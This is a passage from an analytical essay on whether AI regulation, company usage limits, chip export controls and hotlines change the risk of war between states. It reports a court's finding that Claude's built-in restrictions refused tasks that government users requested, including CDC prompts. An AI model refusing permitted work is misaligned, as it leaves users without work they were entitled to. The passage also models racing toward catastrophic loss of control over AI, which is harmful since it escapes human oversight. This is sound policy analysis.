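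These reasons explain why European institutions do not regulate military AI, but not why national parliaments, which have full power over their own armed forces, also choose not to. Secrecy is a better explanation for the parliaments' choice. Inspectors can ask for the documentation of a high-risk civilian system. If the same rules covered a targeting system, its provider would have to record which vehicles it recognises and in what weather it fails, and an enemy who obtained that file would know how to hide from the system.

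The need for secrecy is a good reason to exempt military AI from public registers, but a much weaker reason to exempt it from testing. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons already requires testing and senior approval without requiring the results to be published, and an independent inspector with a security clearance could do similar work elsewhere.

The EU's legislators also argued in the recital that public international law is the more appropriate framework for AI in the use of lethal force. That law governs how armies fight and when a state may use force. However, it sets no reliability standard for the software on a patrol drone, so it offers little protection against a clash that neither government wanted.

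### The case for narrowing the exemption

In 2022, while the Act was still a draft, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, a civil-society group, raised concerns about whether the exemption would cover systems that private companies developed on their own initiative to sell to armies. It also asked about activities that need not involve lethal force, such as peacekeeping (ECNL 2022). The final text exempts the companies' systems, and the recital's reference to other "military and defence activities" suggests that the exemption covers activities like peacekeeping too.

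*The AI Act National Security Exception* argues that the exclusion contradicts earlier EU case law. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice held that national security did not free governments from EU privacy law when they ordered telecoms companies to keep or hand over customers' data. By the same reasoning, a company that builds AI for a security service might still have duties under EU law. The argument is weaker for armies in combat. In a 2021 case about a Slovenian soldier, the court held that EU working-time rules could cover routine guard duty but not military operations. If a court made a similar distinction for AI, it might apply the Act to an army's recruitment software but probably not to its targeting software.

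The European Commission's guidelines on prohibited practices also favour a narrow reading of the Act's exclusions, according to eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. This gives companies a reason to be careful about labelling a system as military, since a prohibited practice can bring a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover. But the guidelines cannot remove an exclusion that is in the Act itself.

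Romansky argues that the EU should align its civilian and military AI rules, because both fields use the same techniques and armies may buy products that weren't designed for war. Britain is no longer bound by EU law and plans to spend more than $6.6 billion on autonomous systems by 2030. *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) calls for mandatory testing and more openness about how the British armed forces use AI.

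Cole and Wilkinson also describe an American strike on a school in Iran. An algorithm reportedly identified the target, allegedly from out-of-date data, and the people overseeing it failed to catch the error. The AI Act's high-risk rules are meant to prevent bad data and weak oversight in civilian products. Similar rules for armed forces might well have helped in this case, and in peacetime they could stop a drone from attacking a neighbour's ship by mistake.

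The benefit for relations between states would still be limited. A European law would not apply to Russia's drones, and even thorough tests cannot show how one side's equipment will react to a rival's secret systems. Extending civilian standards to armies would mainly reduce accidents caused by a state's own faulty software. That is a reason to adopt such standards, but a state can do so through its own weapons reviews without changing civilian law.

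### The Paris Call and the Manchester Compact

Nine governments, including France, Britain and Japan, and nine companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, support the Paris Call of November 2026 (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). They promise to work on common tests for the most advanced AI models and to share information about serious cyber incidents and losses of control over AI. The text contains no commitment on military use and no exemption for it. Warnings about cyber incidents could help a government avoid blaming the wrong country for an attack, but the United States, China and Russia did not sign.

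The Manchester Compact is still a proposal. Britain wants the G20, a group of large economies that includes all three of those countries, to agree on it in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) gives its core principle as "humans must always retain control over AI systems", which could apply to weapons as well as civilian AI. But the announcement presents the principle as a response to AI that improves itself without human direction, and its four proposed guardrails do not mention armed forces. Two months earlier, the British government had announced a partnership with the United States on military AI and autonomy.

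## Does regulating civilian AI change the risk of war indirectly?

Regulating civilian AI can change the risk of war indirectly, but today's laws probably change it only slightly. Whether regulation raises or lowers the risk depends on who else regulates. In simple models of technology races, a safety rule can make a disaster more likely if it binds only the leading country, and much less likely if it binds both rivals. The disaster in these models is an accident with a dangerous technology, so their results apply to war only where such an accident could start or widen one.

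### The argument that it makes no difference

A sceptic could argue that civilian AI laws don't change the risk of war, because they exempt armed forces, which can build or buy whatever AI they need. Armies would therefore have the same weapons with or without the laws.

The first premise is largely true, but a law can still affect an exempt army by changing the market it buys from. If a safety law leads a factory to fit better brakes to all its trucks, an exempt army that buys those trucks gets the better brakes too.

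The second premise holds well for small, specialised software. An arms company needs only a few engineers and a modest number of chips to train a model that recognises tanks. The premise is much weaker for systems built on the largest commercial models. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites an estimate by the news site The Information that Anthropic alone signed computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. No defence ministry has an AI budget close to that. A government could seize or fund such a project, but it would still need the same chips and many of the same people.

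Armed forces also borrow commercial staff. Anthropic reportedly placed half a dozen engineers inside the National Security Agency to work on offensive cyber operations, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. The agency would have less reason to bring in a company's engineers if it could easily do this work alone. This single case does not show that missile or drone units depend on commercial companies as much, since general-purpose models are unusually useful in cyber operations.

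Even if both premises were true, the conclusion would not follow, because governments also act on what they expect a rival to be able to do in a few years. A law that slows a country's AI industry could change those expectations before it affects any of the country's weapons.

### Effects on military systems

Civilian rules are most likely to help by improving the reliability of models that armies also use. If a law makes a developer test its model for invented facts, and the developer fixes the problems it finds, an army that builds a decision-support system on the same model gets the improvement too. This could lower p, the chance that an encounter between rival forces becomes an incident. But civilian tests do not show how a model performs when radar is jammed or an enemy uses decoys, and an army may retrain the model in ways that undo the fix.

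People may also rely more on a model that makes fewer mistakes, so a safer model need not make the whole system safer. In a hypothetical case, officers use a model for 1,000 threat assessments a year and it raises a false alarm in 2% of them, or 20 in total. If the rate falls to 1% but the officers come to trust the model and use it for 3,000 assessments, they get 30 false alarms.

Security rules make it harder for a rival to steal a model, so they help the leading country stay ahead. Whether that makes war less likely depends on how the rival reacts to being behind.

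Regulation could also slow commercial progress, and military progress with it. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three competing companies get through this period in 18 months. It lasts 69 months under a common rule that sets the share of computing power each company can spend on research to maximise their joint payoff. These figures describe a scenario and are not a forecast. If military progress slowed too, armies would have longer to test new systems and train their officers, but they would also wait longer for software that could assess a missile warning faster and give a leader more time to think.

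No American rule slows companies in this way. In September 2026 six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for safety controls and audits but does not limit the speed of AI development. In Gan's model, the accord would not slow the race. At the launch, the vice president said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Armed forces adopt new technology slowly, so even a slowdown would have little effect on the weapons they field next year.

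Some engineers and investors might also move to defence if civilian rules make commercial AI less profitable and military AI stays exempt. Military AI would then advance faster. But they could equally move to another country or leave AI altogether. The engineers at the National Security Agency don't show that regulation pushes people into defence, since nothing suggests that they went there because of it. To measure any such shift, researchers would have to compare hiring and investment before and after a law took effect. They could not start doing this for the EU's high-risk rules until December 2027.

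Civilian AI laws produce records that a treaty might need. To comply with California's law on frontier models, for example, companies have to count the operations in their training runs and report serious safety incidents. *The Closing Window* (2026) recommends that governments track AI hardware and learn more about what models can do, so that they can restrain development later if they judge it necessary. It also proposes that the United States and China tell each other where their major AI data centres are. These records would not by themselves lower the risk of war. Rivals would have to agree to exchange them and find a way to check them, and a company's records would not reveal a secret military project.

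### How a race trades safety for speed

A slowdown in one country also changes its position relative to its rivals, and a country in a close race may take fewer safety precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, because precautions slow it down, and the highest score wins. The probability that the winner's AI works equals the winner's safety level. If the AI doesn't work, it causes a disaster for everyone.

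Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 minus its "enmity" towards that rival, so if enmity is 1, the rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose country A is ahead of country B by 0.3, enmity is 0.6, and both countries know this. If A chose complete safety, B could win by setting its own safety just below 0.7. B would do so, because winning this way is worth about 0.7 to it and A's victory is worth only 0.4. A therefore has to cut its safety too, but it can stop at 0.5. To overtake A then, B would have to go below 0.2, which would be worth slightly less than 0.2 to it. Letting A win is worth 0.5 × 0.4, which is also 0.2, so B no longer gains by overtaking. The general rule is:

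**Leader's safety = capability gap ÷ enmity (but never more than 1)**

In this example A wins the race, but there is a 50% chance of disaster. If the gap were only 0.1, the chance would be 83%.

Better information can make the race more dangerous. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 2, the formulas in Armstrong and colleagues give no risk of disaster if neither team knows either capability. The risk is 33% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if each knows both. A team that knows nothing has an even chance of winning and would lose as much as it gained by cutting safety. A team that knows it is weak has more reason to cut safety. When both capabilities are known, a strong team will also cut safety if its rival is close behind.

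Making capabilities public can also reduce the risk, because a team that can see it is well ahead can be careful without losing its lead. With an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 0.5, the risk is 78% if each team knows only its own capability, but 67% if both teams' capabilities are public.

In that model the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck and made the racers two states that want a new military technology. A state's chance of winning depends on its lead, which is its score minus its rival's:

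**Chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−m × lead))**

Here exp is the exponential function and m measures how decisive a small lead is. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning if m is 1, 65% if m is 6 and over 99% if m is 50. If m is low, a state has little to gain by cutting safety. In the main example, making capabilities public is safer than keeping them private if m is below about 6, and more dangerous if m is above that.

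This matters for civilian laws that make companies publish what their models can do. Publication probably reduces the danger while progress is uncertain, but it could increase the danger when two countries are nearly level and a small lead would decide the race. Nobody has measured m for military AI.

Emery-Xu and colleagues find both patterns in the Cold War. Secrecy made the missile race worse. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union exaggerated its missile force and hid the real numbers. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly. By 1961, when the Americans learned the truth, they had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. In the race to launch a satellite, by contrast, the two countries were close, and the public launch of Sputnik in 1957 pushed President Eisenhower to speed up the delayed American programme.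 These cases fit the model, but the paper gives only one race for each combination of secrecy and gap, which is too few to test it.

The basic model assumes that only the winner uses the technology, but both sides would field AI weapons. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's choices also affect the risk, safety generally fell, because each state got only part of the benefit of its own caution. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a two-player game in which unsafe choices brought faster progress but a higher chance of a setback at the end. Players who fell behind tended to choose the unsafe option, though a cabinet with advisers and months to decide might behave differently.

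Some accidents in such a race could lead to war. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of technology races, gives inadvertent crisis escalation as an example of the risks that states share when they deploy a technology too early. An army that fields a missile-warning system before it works properly creates this kind of risk, but a company that rushes out a chatbot that gives bad medical advice does not.

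### One-sided and mutual rules

Now suppose a law sets a minimum safety level of 0.6 for countries A and B, with the same gap and enmity as before. Armstrong and colleagues did not study such a law, but their model implies its effects.

| Who must meet the minimum? | Who wins? | Winner's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | A | 0.5 | 50% |
| Only A | B | just under 0.3 | about 70% |
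| Both | A | just under 0.9 | about 10% |

If the law binds only A, B can win with a safety level just below 0.3. B prefers this to letting A win, which B values at 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The law forbids A from cutting its own safety in response. If the law binds both countries, B cannot go below 0.6, so A can raise its own safety to almost 0.9 and still win.

This law covers the military project itself, but actual civilian laws exempt it and would affect the race only through the companies that supply it. If a civilian law lowers A's capability by 0.1, the gap shrinks to 0.2, A's safety falls to 0.33 and the chance of disaster rises to 67%. If B passes the same law and also loses 0.1, the gap returns to 0.3 and the chance of disaster falls to its original 50%.

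The result also depends on which country regulates. If only B slows down by 0.1, the gap widens to 0.4 and the chance of disaster falls to 33%. A European law that slowed European companies would have a different effect from an American law that slowed the leading companies.

A more detailed model is more favorable to one-sided restraint. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) considers a follower that is six months behind and initially gets 81% of its progress by picking up the leader's discoveries. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less to copy, so it takes 12 months to catch up. The danger in this model is a catastrophic failure or loss of control over AI. Its probability is 80% if both countries race, 29% if the leader alone pauses for a year, and 27% if both do.

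A short pause by the leader therefore brings almost all the benefit in this example, but a longer one would let the follower overtake. Some domestic rules also backfire. A monthly ceiling on risk makes the leader's own programme safer but increases the danger to the world, because it slows the leader at a late stage, when AI is highly capable and the follower can catch up.

The results depend heavily on the assumption that the danger from both countries ends when the first one finishes. Under that assumption, a two-year mutual pause cuts the probability of catastrophe to 7%. If the follower's programme remains dangerous until it finishes too, the probability with the same pause is 79%.

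### Does regulation give the lead to a rival?

Many American politicians and executives think regulating civilian AI could indirectly change the risk of war. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Vice President Vance has argued that, now that AI can be made into a weapon, the United States can protect its own AI only by leading the field. President Trump told reporters in September 2026, "Whoever wins with AI wins". According to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a precautionary slowdown that month but warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead. The company had already written that "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead", Olson and Schechner reported.

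This worry implies a higher risk of war only if a large lead keeps the peace. An old argument in international relations is that it does, because a much stronger country can get what it wants without fighting and a weaker one would be foolish to attack it. If this is right, a civilian law that made the United States lose its lead would raise d, the expected number of deliberate attacks.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* replies that speed alone does not make a country secure, especially if nobody fully controls the resulting systems. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would take time and money away from safety research and make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on that research.

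Advocates of regulation can also argue that most rules would slow AI development much less than a halt would. If required tests delay each release by two weeks, a country that is six months ahead loses about a thirteenth of its lead, provided the delays do not add up. In Gan's model of competing companies, cutting research's share of computing power from 50% to 25% delays the final stage by only about four months, from month 18 to month 22. The delay is short because computing power keeps growing in the meantime and doubling research spending does not double the results.

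A lead does not always prevent war either. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that a state may attack to stop a rival from developing a technology that would shift power against it. The historical evidence they review is mixed. Early studies found that wars were more likely after rapid arms build-ups. A 1997 study found the same for most arms races, but not for those between bitter rivals or those involving nuclear build-ups. These studies counted existing kinds of weapons, so they provide little evidence about a race to invent a new one.

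The objection is strong against a long halt by the leading country alone but weak against moderate testing rules. Neither side has shown how a civilian AI law affects the risk of war. The race models rest on assumed values, and the papers presenting them include no tests on the effects of an actual AI law. Such tests would be hard to do well because the laws are new and wars between states are rare.

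### A limit that also binds governments

The strongest case against the sceptic is a limit on AI development that covers state projects as well as companies. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft of such a limit, written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that works on the dangers of advanced AI. It defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The main aim is to stop anyone from building superintelligence before people know how to control it, but Scher and colleagues also expect a halt to reduce instability between states.

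Each country would promise not to train, or let anyone under its authority train, any new model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. California's law applies only above 10²⁶, a hundred times more. Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Countries would also have to ban some AI research and move any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 processors, worth about $500,000 in 2025, into facilities open to monitoring.

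These limits would still apply if an army built its own model or ordered one from a contractor, so the sceptic's first premise would no longer hold. The agreement would also work like the mutual rule in the table, since neither country could gain by training a larger model while the other held back. Because it binds states, it is both arms control and civilian regulation.

The agreement would not affect most of today's AI weapons. Armies could keep using existing models, including for targeting, and could train small models without approval. Training software to guide a drone to a tank takes far less than 10²² operations. The agreement would mainly affect future systems that need much more powerful models. It might therefore prevent a sudden shift in power between states, but it would do little to prevent a clash between the drones they already have.

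Scher and colleagues concede that their proposal "cedes the U.S. technological lead" and that governments do not yet have the will to adopt it. They still prefer it to a pause by the United States alone, which they estimate would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up. Countries that are behind may want something in return for joining. *The IAEA Solution* models a bargain in which the lagging country gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries with it. In the model, such a pact can sometimes hold without an outside enforcer.

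A pause also becomes harder to sustain as it goes on. In Gan's two-country model, computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the time a cheating follower needs to catch up falls from 12 months at the start to under six after two years. Both countries would have to watch each other more closely, and in the main example the cost of doing so exceeds the benefit after about 19 months, whereas Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last for decades.

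Enforcement could itself cause a war. Under the draft, members would first use diplomacy and sanctions against a country building superintelligence, but could then disrupt the project by other means. The draft would also concentrate chips in known facilities, partly because these are easier to disable. If members launched an air strike on a data centre in a nuclear-armed country, d would rise, and the country might well retaliate. Whether the agreement reduced the overall risk of war would depend on how often members had to consider such attacks and how often it prevented more dangerous conflicts.

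## Can companies and export controls keep civilian AI out of weapons?

Companies and export controls can keep some civilian AI out of some weapons, but not reliably. A company can forbid an army from using its models for certain purposes, and a government can stop its companies from selling chips to a rival. Both restrictions work best on the largest AI models, which few companies can build and which need thousands of advanced chips. They barely affect the small models that steer drones.

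### Anthropic's two limits

In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its model Claude for two purposes. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Biddle reports in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) that the companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to "warfighting".

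Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than its terms for ordinary customers. The military terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do, and could not change or switch off a model after delivering it.

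In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for a new clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. Pentagon officials replied that a supplier should not decide how the country fights. AFPI, a think tank that backed the government in court, calls such limits "a private veto over lawful operations". It is fair to object that voters cannot remove a company's executives, but the Pentagon could always have rejected the terms and bought from someone else, and Amodei had offered to help it switch.

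Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth instead gave Anthropic a deadline of 27 February 2026 and threatened it with two contradictory penalties. He might label the company a supply chain risk, which would exclude it from sensitive military systems as a danger to them, or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without limits, on the ground that the military could not do without it. Amodei publicly refused the day before the deadline. About an hour before the deadline expired, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced the supply chain risk label and told military contractors to end all business with the company. The Pentagon would keep using Claude for up to six months while it changed suppliers.

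### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled in California that the government had illegally punished the company for criticising it. She also found that Anthropic did not fit the first law's definition of a supply chain risk, which concerns sabotage by an adversary. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings users cannot inspect. The day after Hegseth formally signed the designation, his under secretary, Emil Michael, had written "I think we are very close here" in an email to Amodei about a draft contract.

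The ban survived because the second law still applied to Anthropic. Michael announced after the ruling that the company remained a supply chain risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington agreed with him by two votes to one. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that the majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that Claude was a security risk. The majority also noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks government users requested.

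That argument is stronger than the one about sabotage, because a model that has learned to refuse some requests could fail an officer in the middle of an operation, even if the contract allowed the task. Judge Lin had examined one case of refusal, in which the ordinary commercial version of Claude rejected some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. She found that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

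CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a commentary from a technology industry association, criticises the appeals ruling for leaving contractors unsure what conduct could get them excluded. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the judges to grant the request because the court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. In late November the case was still open and the Pentagon's ban still applied.

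### What a refusal changes

The Pentagon replaced Claude almost completely in about six months. On 10 September, Michael said about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models, and everything on the Maven targeting system had moved months earlier (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Because Claude stayed in service during the change, the refusal left no obvious gap in what the Pentagon could do.

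Anthropic's rivals made this possible. Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance* reports that OpenAI and xAI accepted the Pentagon's demands. OpenAI says that its contract has limits too, but the clause it published on autonomous weapons applies only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy already requires human control. The clause adds little because the Pentagon's own directive permits autonomous weapons after senior officials approve them, and the Pentagon can rewrite the directive. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, found in contract papers that the Pentagon also wanted a tool from OpenAI with "minimal refusal rates".

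A company's pledge to keep its AI out of weapons lasts only as long as its management wants it to. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against the company's work on Maven. Google let the contract expire and pledged not to build AI for weapons, and other companies took over the work. In February 2025 Google removed the pledge from its principles, and two of its executives wrote that democracies should lead the development of AI. Five months later Google signed one of the $200 million contracts.

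A refusal would matter more if the supplier's model were far better than the others, or if every supplier refused. Michael called the Pentagon's reliance on a single model a mistake, and the Pentagon now buys several. If four suppliers each had an independent 50% chance of refusing a particular use, all four would refuse one time in sixteen. Their decisions are not independent, however, since employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in support of Anthropic and might press their employers to take the same position. Even if every supplier refused, the government could invoke the Defense Production Act or run an open-weight model on its own computers.

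Anthropic's limits would also have done little to reduce interstate risk even if the Pentagon had accepted them. The limit on surveillance protected Americans from their own government. The limit on autonomous warfare could have prevented some accidents by keeping an unreliable model away from the decision to fire, but it did not cover decision-support systems such as Maven, and it would have bound only one side in any crisis. The dispute did not keep Anthropic's AI away from the military entirely. Judge Lin cited news reports from around April that the Pentagon's National Security Agency had begun using the company's newer model, Mythos.

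### What American chip controls restrict

Export controls target the other side's forces, so they avoid that last problem. Since October 2022, American companies have needed a licence to sell the most powerful AI chips to China. The rules score a chip by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. The main threshold for needing a licence is 4,800. Nvidia's H200 can perform 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,800. Separate rules restrict sales to the Chinese military.

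The US still requires a licence to export Nvidia's H200 chip to China, but it has become more willing to grant one. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue. A month later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for chips that score below 21,000. Exporters have to show, among other things, that the buyer will not put the chips to military use. This is difficult to check, because a Chinese cloud company could keep all the chips in its own building and still run an army's software on them.

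Chinese companies could also rent chips that never entered China. A firm in Beijing might train a model in a Malaysian data centre and bring home only the finished file. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a rule against this in November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that an exporter needs a licence if it knows the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold is a combined score of 12 million, with linked data centres counted together. Data centres already providing this much have 90 days from 19 November to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for most sales of advanced chips to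 Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass them on.

A score of 12 million equals about 760 H200s, which is a small number for a company training a leading language model but a large one for an arms maker. If 700 of these chips ran at 40% of their maximum speed, they would perform 10²² operations in about five hours. That is far more computation than it takes to train drone-guidance software.

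The same rule repealed an earlier attempt to control the models themselves. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) had put export controls on the trained parameters of some advanced closed models, which their developers do not publish. The Trump administration never enforced the framework.

### The effect on China

Chip controls have hindered Chinese AI companies. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had postponed a new model after failing to train it on chips from the Chinese company Huawei. Moonshot, another Chinese developer, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas chips, according to unnamed sources in The Business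 Times (November 2026).

But export controls have not stopped Chinese AI companies. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 chips that Nvidia had weakened to comply with the first version of the rules. Scher and colleagues estimated that a Chinese company could catch up about six months into an American pause in AI development. Nobody can say how much shorter the gap would be without the controls, because American companies also have more money to spend, and Chinese companies have obtained some restricted chips through smugglers or by renting them abroad.

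The evidence on Chinese military AI is much thinner, and points to a smaller effect. In *Silicon Twist* (2022), Fedasiuk, Elmgren and Lu of Georgetown University searched the People's Liberation Army's public purchase records from 2020 and found only 97 AI chips, nearly all American-designed. Secret purchases would not appear there, so the true number must be higher. But a buyer who needs only dozens of chips can get them from old stock or a smuggler. In January 2024 Reuters found that Chinese military bodies and universities had kept buying small batches of restricted Nvidia chips after the controls began. The Harbin Institute of Technology, which is under American sanctions, had bought six.

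Six chips are enough to train a model that recognises ships, but not a leading language model. Export controls probably matter more for military work that uses a lot of computing power every day, such as searching satellite images of a whole continent for missile trucks. A shortage of chips for such searches could make nuclear forces safer from a surprise attack. There is no good public evidence that a lack of American chips has delayed or cancelled a particular Chinese weapon, though Chinese secrecy would make such a delay hard to see.

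### Models that anyone can download

An army that cannot buy enough chips to train a large model can still download an existing one. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at the army's Academy of Military Science, had built a military chatbot called ChatBIT on Llama 2, an open-weight model from the American company Meta. They had adapted it for gathering intelligence and answering questions about operations, using about 100,000 records of military dialogue. Two other researchers, at a state aircraft maker, had used Llama 2 in work on jamming enemy electronics from the air.

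ChatBIT was a version of Meta's Llama model with 13 billion parameters, which take up about 26 gigabytes, less than many video games. Meta's licence prohibited military use, and the company called ChatBIT unauthorised, but it could do nothing more because ChatBIT did not depend on Meta's servers. Within days, Meta announced that American defence agencies and their contractors could use Llama.

Chinese developers now publish strong open-weight models, so American licences no longer matter much here. In October 2025 Reuters described a military vehicle from the state arms company Norinco that ran on DeepSeek's technology, and research at Beihang University that used DeepSeek to help drone swarms respond to small, slow aircraft. Research papers, patents and trade-show vehicles suggest what an army wants, but they are only weak evidence that it has fielded the technology.

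The models that guide drones are smaller still. YOLOv8n, a free model that finds objects in images, has about three million parameters and needs roughly nine billion operations per image. A cheap computer the size of a hand can run it on 30 images a second, which takes about 0.27 trillion operations a second, well under a thousandth of what an H200 can do.

In 2025, Ukrainian military intelligence took apart a V2U, a Russian drone that can reportedly pick its own targets, and found a Chinese minicomputer built around an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a module sold for robots and industrial cameras. The Jetson's performance is far below the threshold in American export controls on China. Broader sanctions already made sales to Russia illegal, but Russia got the module anyway. Tighter rules would have to cover a part that thousands of ordinary factories use. Company policies help even less, because an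 engineer can train a small model from free software without needing any supplier's approval.

### Does denial make war less likely?

Supporters of chip controls argue that an American lead deters China from starting a war, which would lower d, the expected number of deliberate attacks. In race models, a larger lead also lets the leader be more cautious. Both arguments depend on the controls changing the military balance. They seem to change it only slightly at present, because the AI weapons that armies deploy need few chips. The case for the controls rests on the future, when the largest models may do much more of the planning, hacking and weapons research.

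Critics reply that export controls convince China that the United States wants to keep it weak, and that this mistrust undermines talks on military AI. But in November 2024, two years after the controls began, the two governments agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, which is some evidence against the critics' claim. The agreement was short and required little of either side, so the controls might still obstruct a more demanding one.

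Export controls also give Washington something to offer in negotiations. In September 2025 the United States extended its export blacklist to many subsidiaries of listed companies, and China responded with broad controls on rare earths, the metals used in magnets for motors and missiles. At a meeting on 30 October, the two presidents agreed to suspend these measures for a year. But Washington has been using its leverage for trade. When it licenses exports of Nvidia's H200 chip for a share of the revenue, it can no longer offer the same licence in exchange for, say, limits on autonomous weapons near Taiwan.

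The gravest objection is that a country may attack early if it expects denial to make it weaker. In the summer of 1941 the United States cut off Japan's oil, most of which came from American suppliers, and in December Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. The logic needs more than a declining position, though. Suppose that a government values victory at 1, defeat at 0 and lasting peace at 0.5, and that any war costs it 0.1. It has a 40% chance of winning a war today, but expects chip controls to reduce this to 20% in five years. War today is therefore worth 0.3 to it, and war in five years only 0.1. If it puts the chance of a later war at w, the value of waiting is:

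**0.1 × w + 0.5 × (1 − w) = 0.5 − 0.4w**

This is less than 0.3 only if w is above one half, so the government would attack early only if it thought war was more likely than not to come anyway. These numbers are invented, but they show why a state that denies chips to a rival has a strong interest in convincing the rival that it plans no attack.

Chip controls also differ from the 1941 American oil embargo on Japan, which would have left its navy without fuel. The chips China already owns will go on working, and Chinese factories are making more. A more specific worry is that the controls could weaken one of China's reasons to avoid a war over Taiwan. Taiwan's factories make most of the world's advanced chips, and a war would probably wreck them, but China has less to lose from that if American rules already prevent it from buying the best chips. Still, losing the factories would be a small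 part of the harm to China from a war that could also cut off much of its trade and might turn nuclear.

None of these effects looks large today, and the evidence is too weak to say whether they increase or reduce risk overall. Controls limited to military buyers and the largest computing clusters keep most of the possible benefit and give China less reason to think that the aim is to hold back its whole economy. Washington could also say which limits on weapons would persuade it to lift the controls, since the current rules include no such offer.

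## What do hotlines, notifications and rules for encounters achieve?

Hotlines, notifications and rules for encounters can make accidents between rival forces rarer and less likely to lead to fighting, but they do little to restrain a government that wants to fight. The best evidence for them comes from a 1972 agreement between the American and Soviet navies. The telephone lines between Washington and Beijing provide the least encouraging evidence, because Chinese officials have often declined to answer when relations were bad. Researchers have proposed similar measures for AI weapons, and in September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, which has not yet been tested in a crisis.

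### Why rivals keep them

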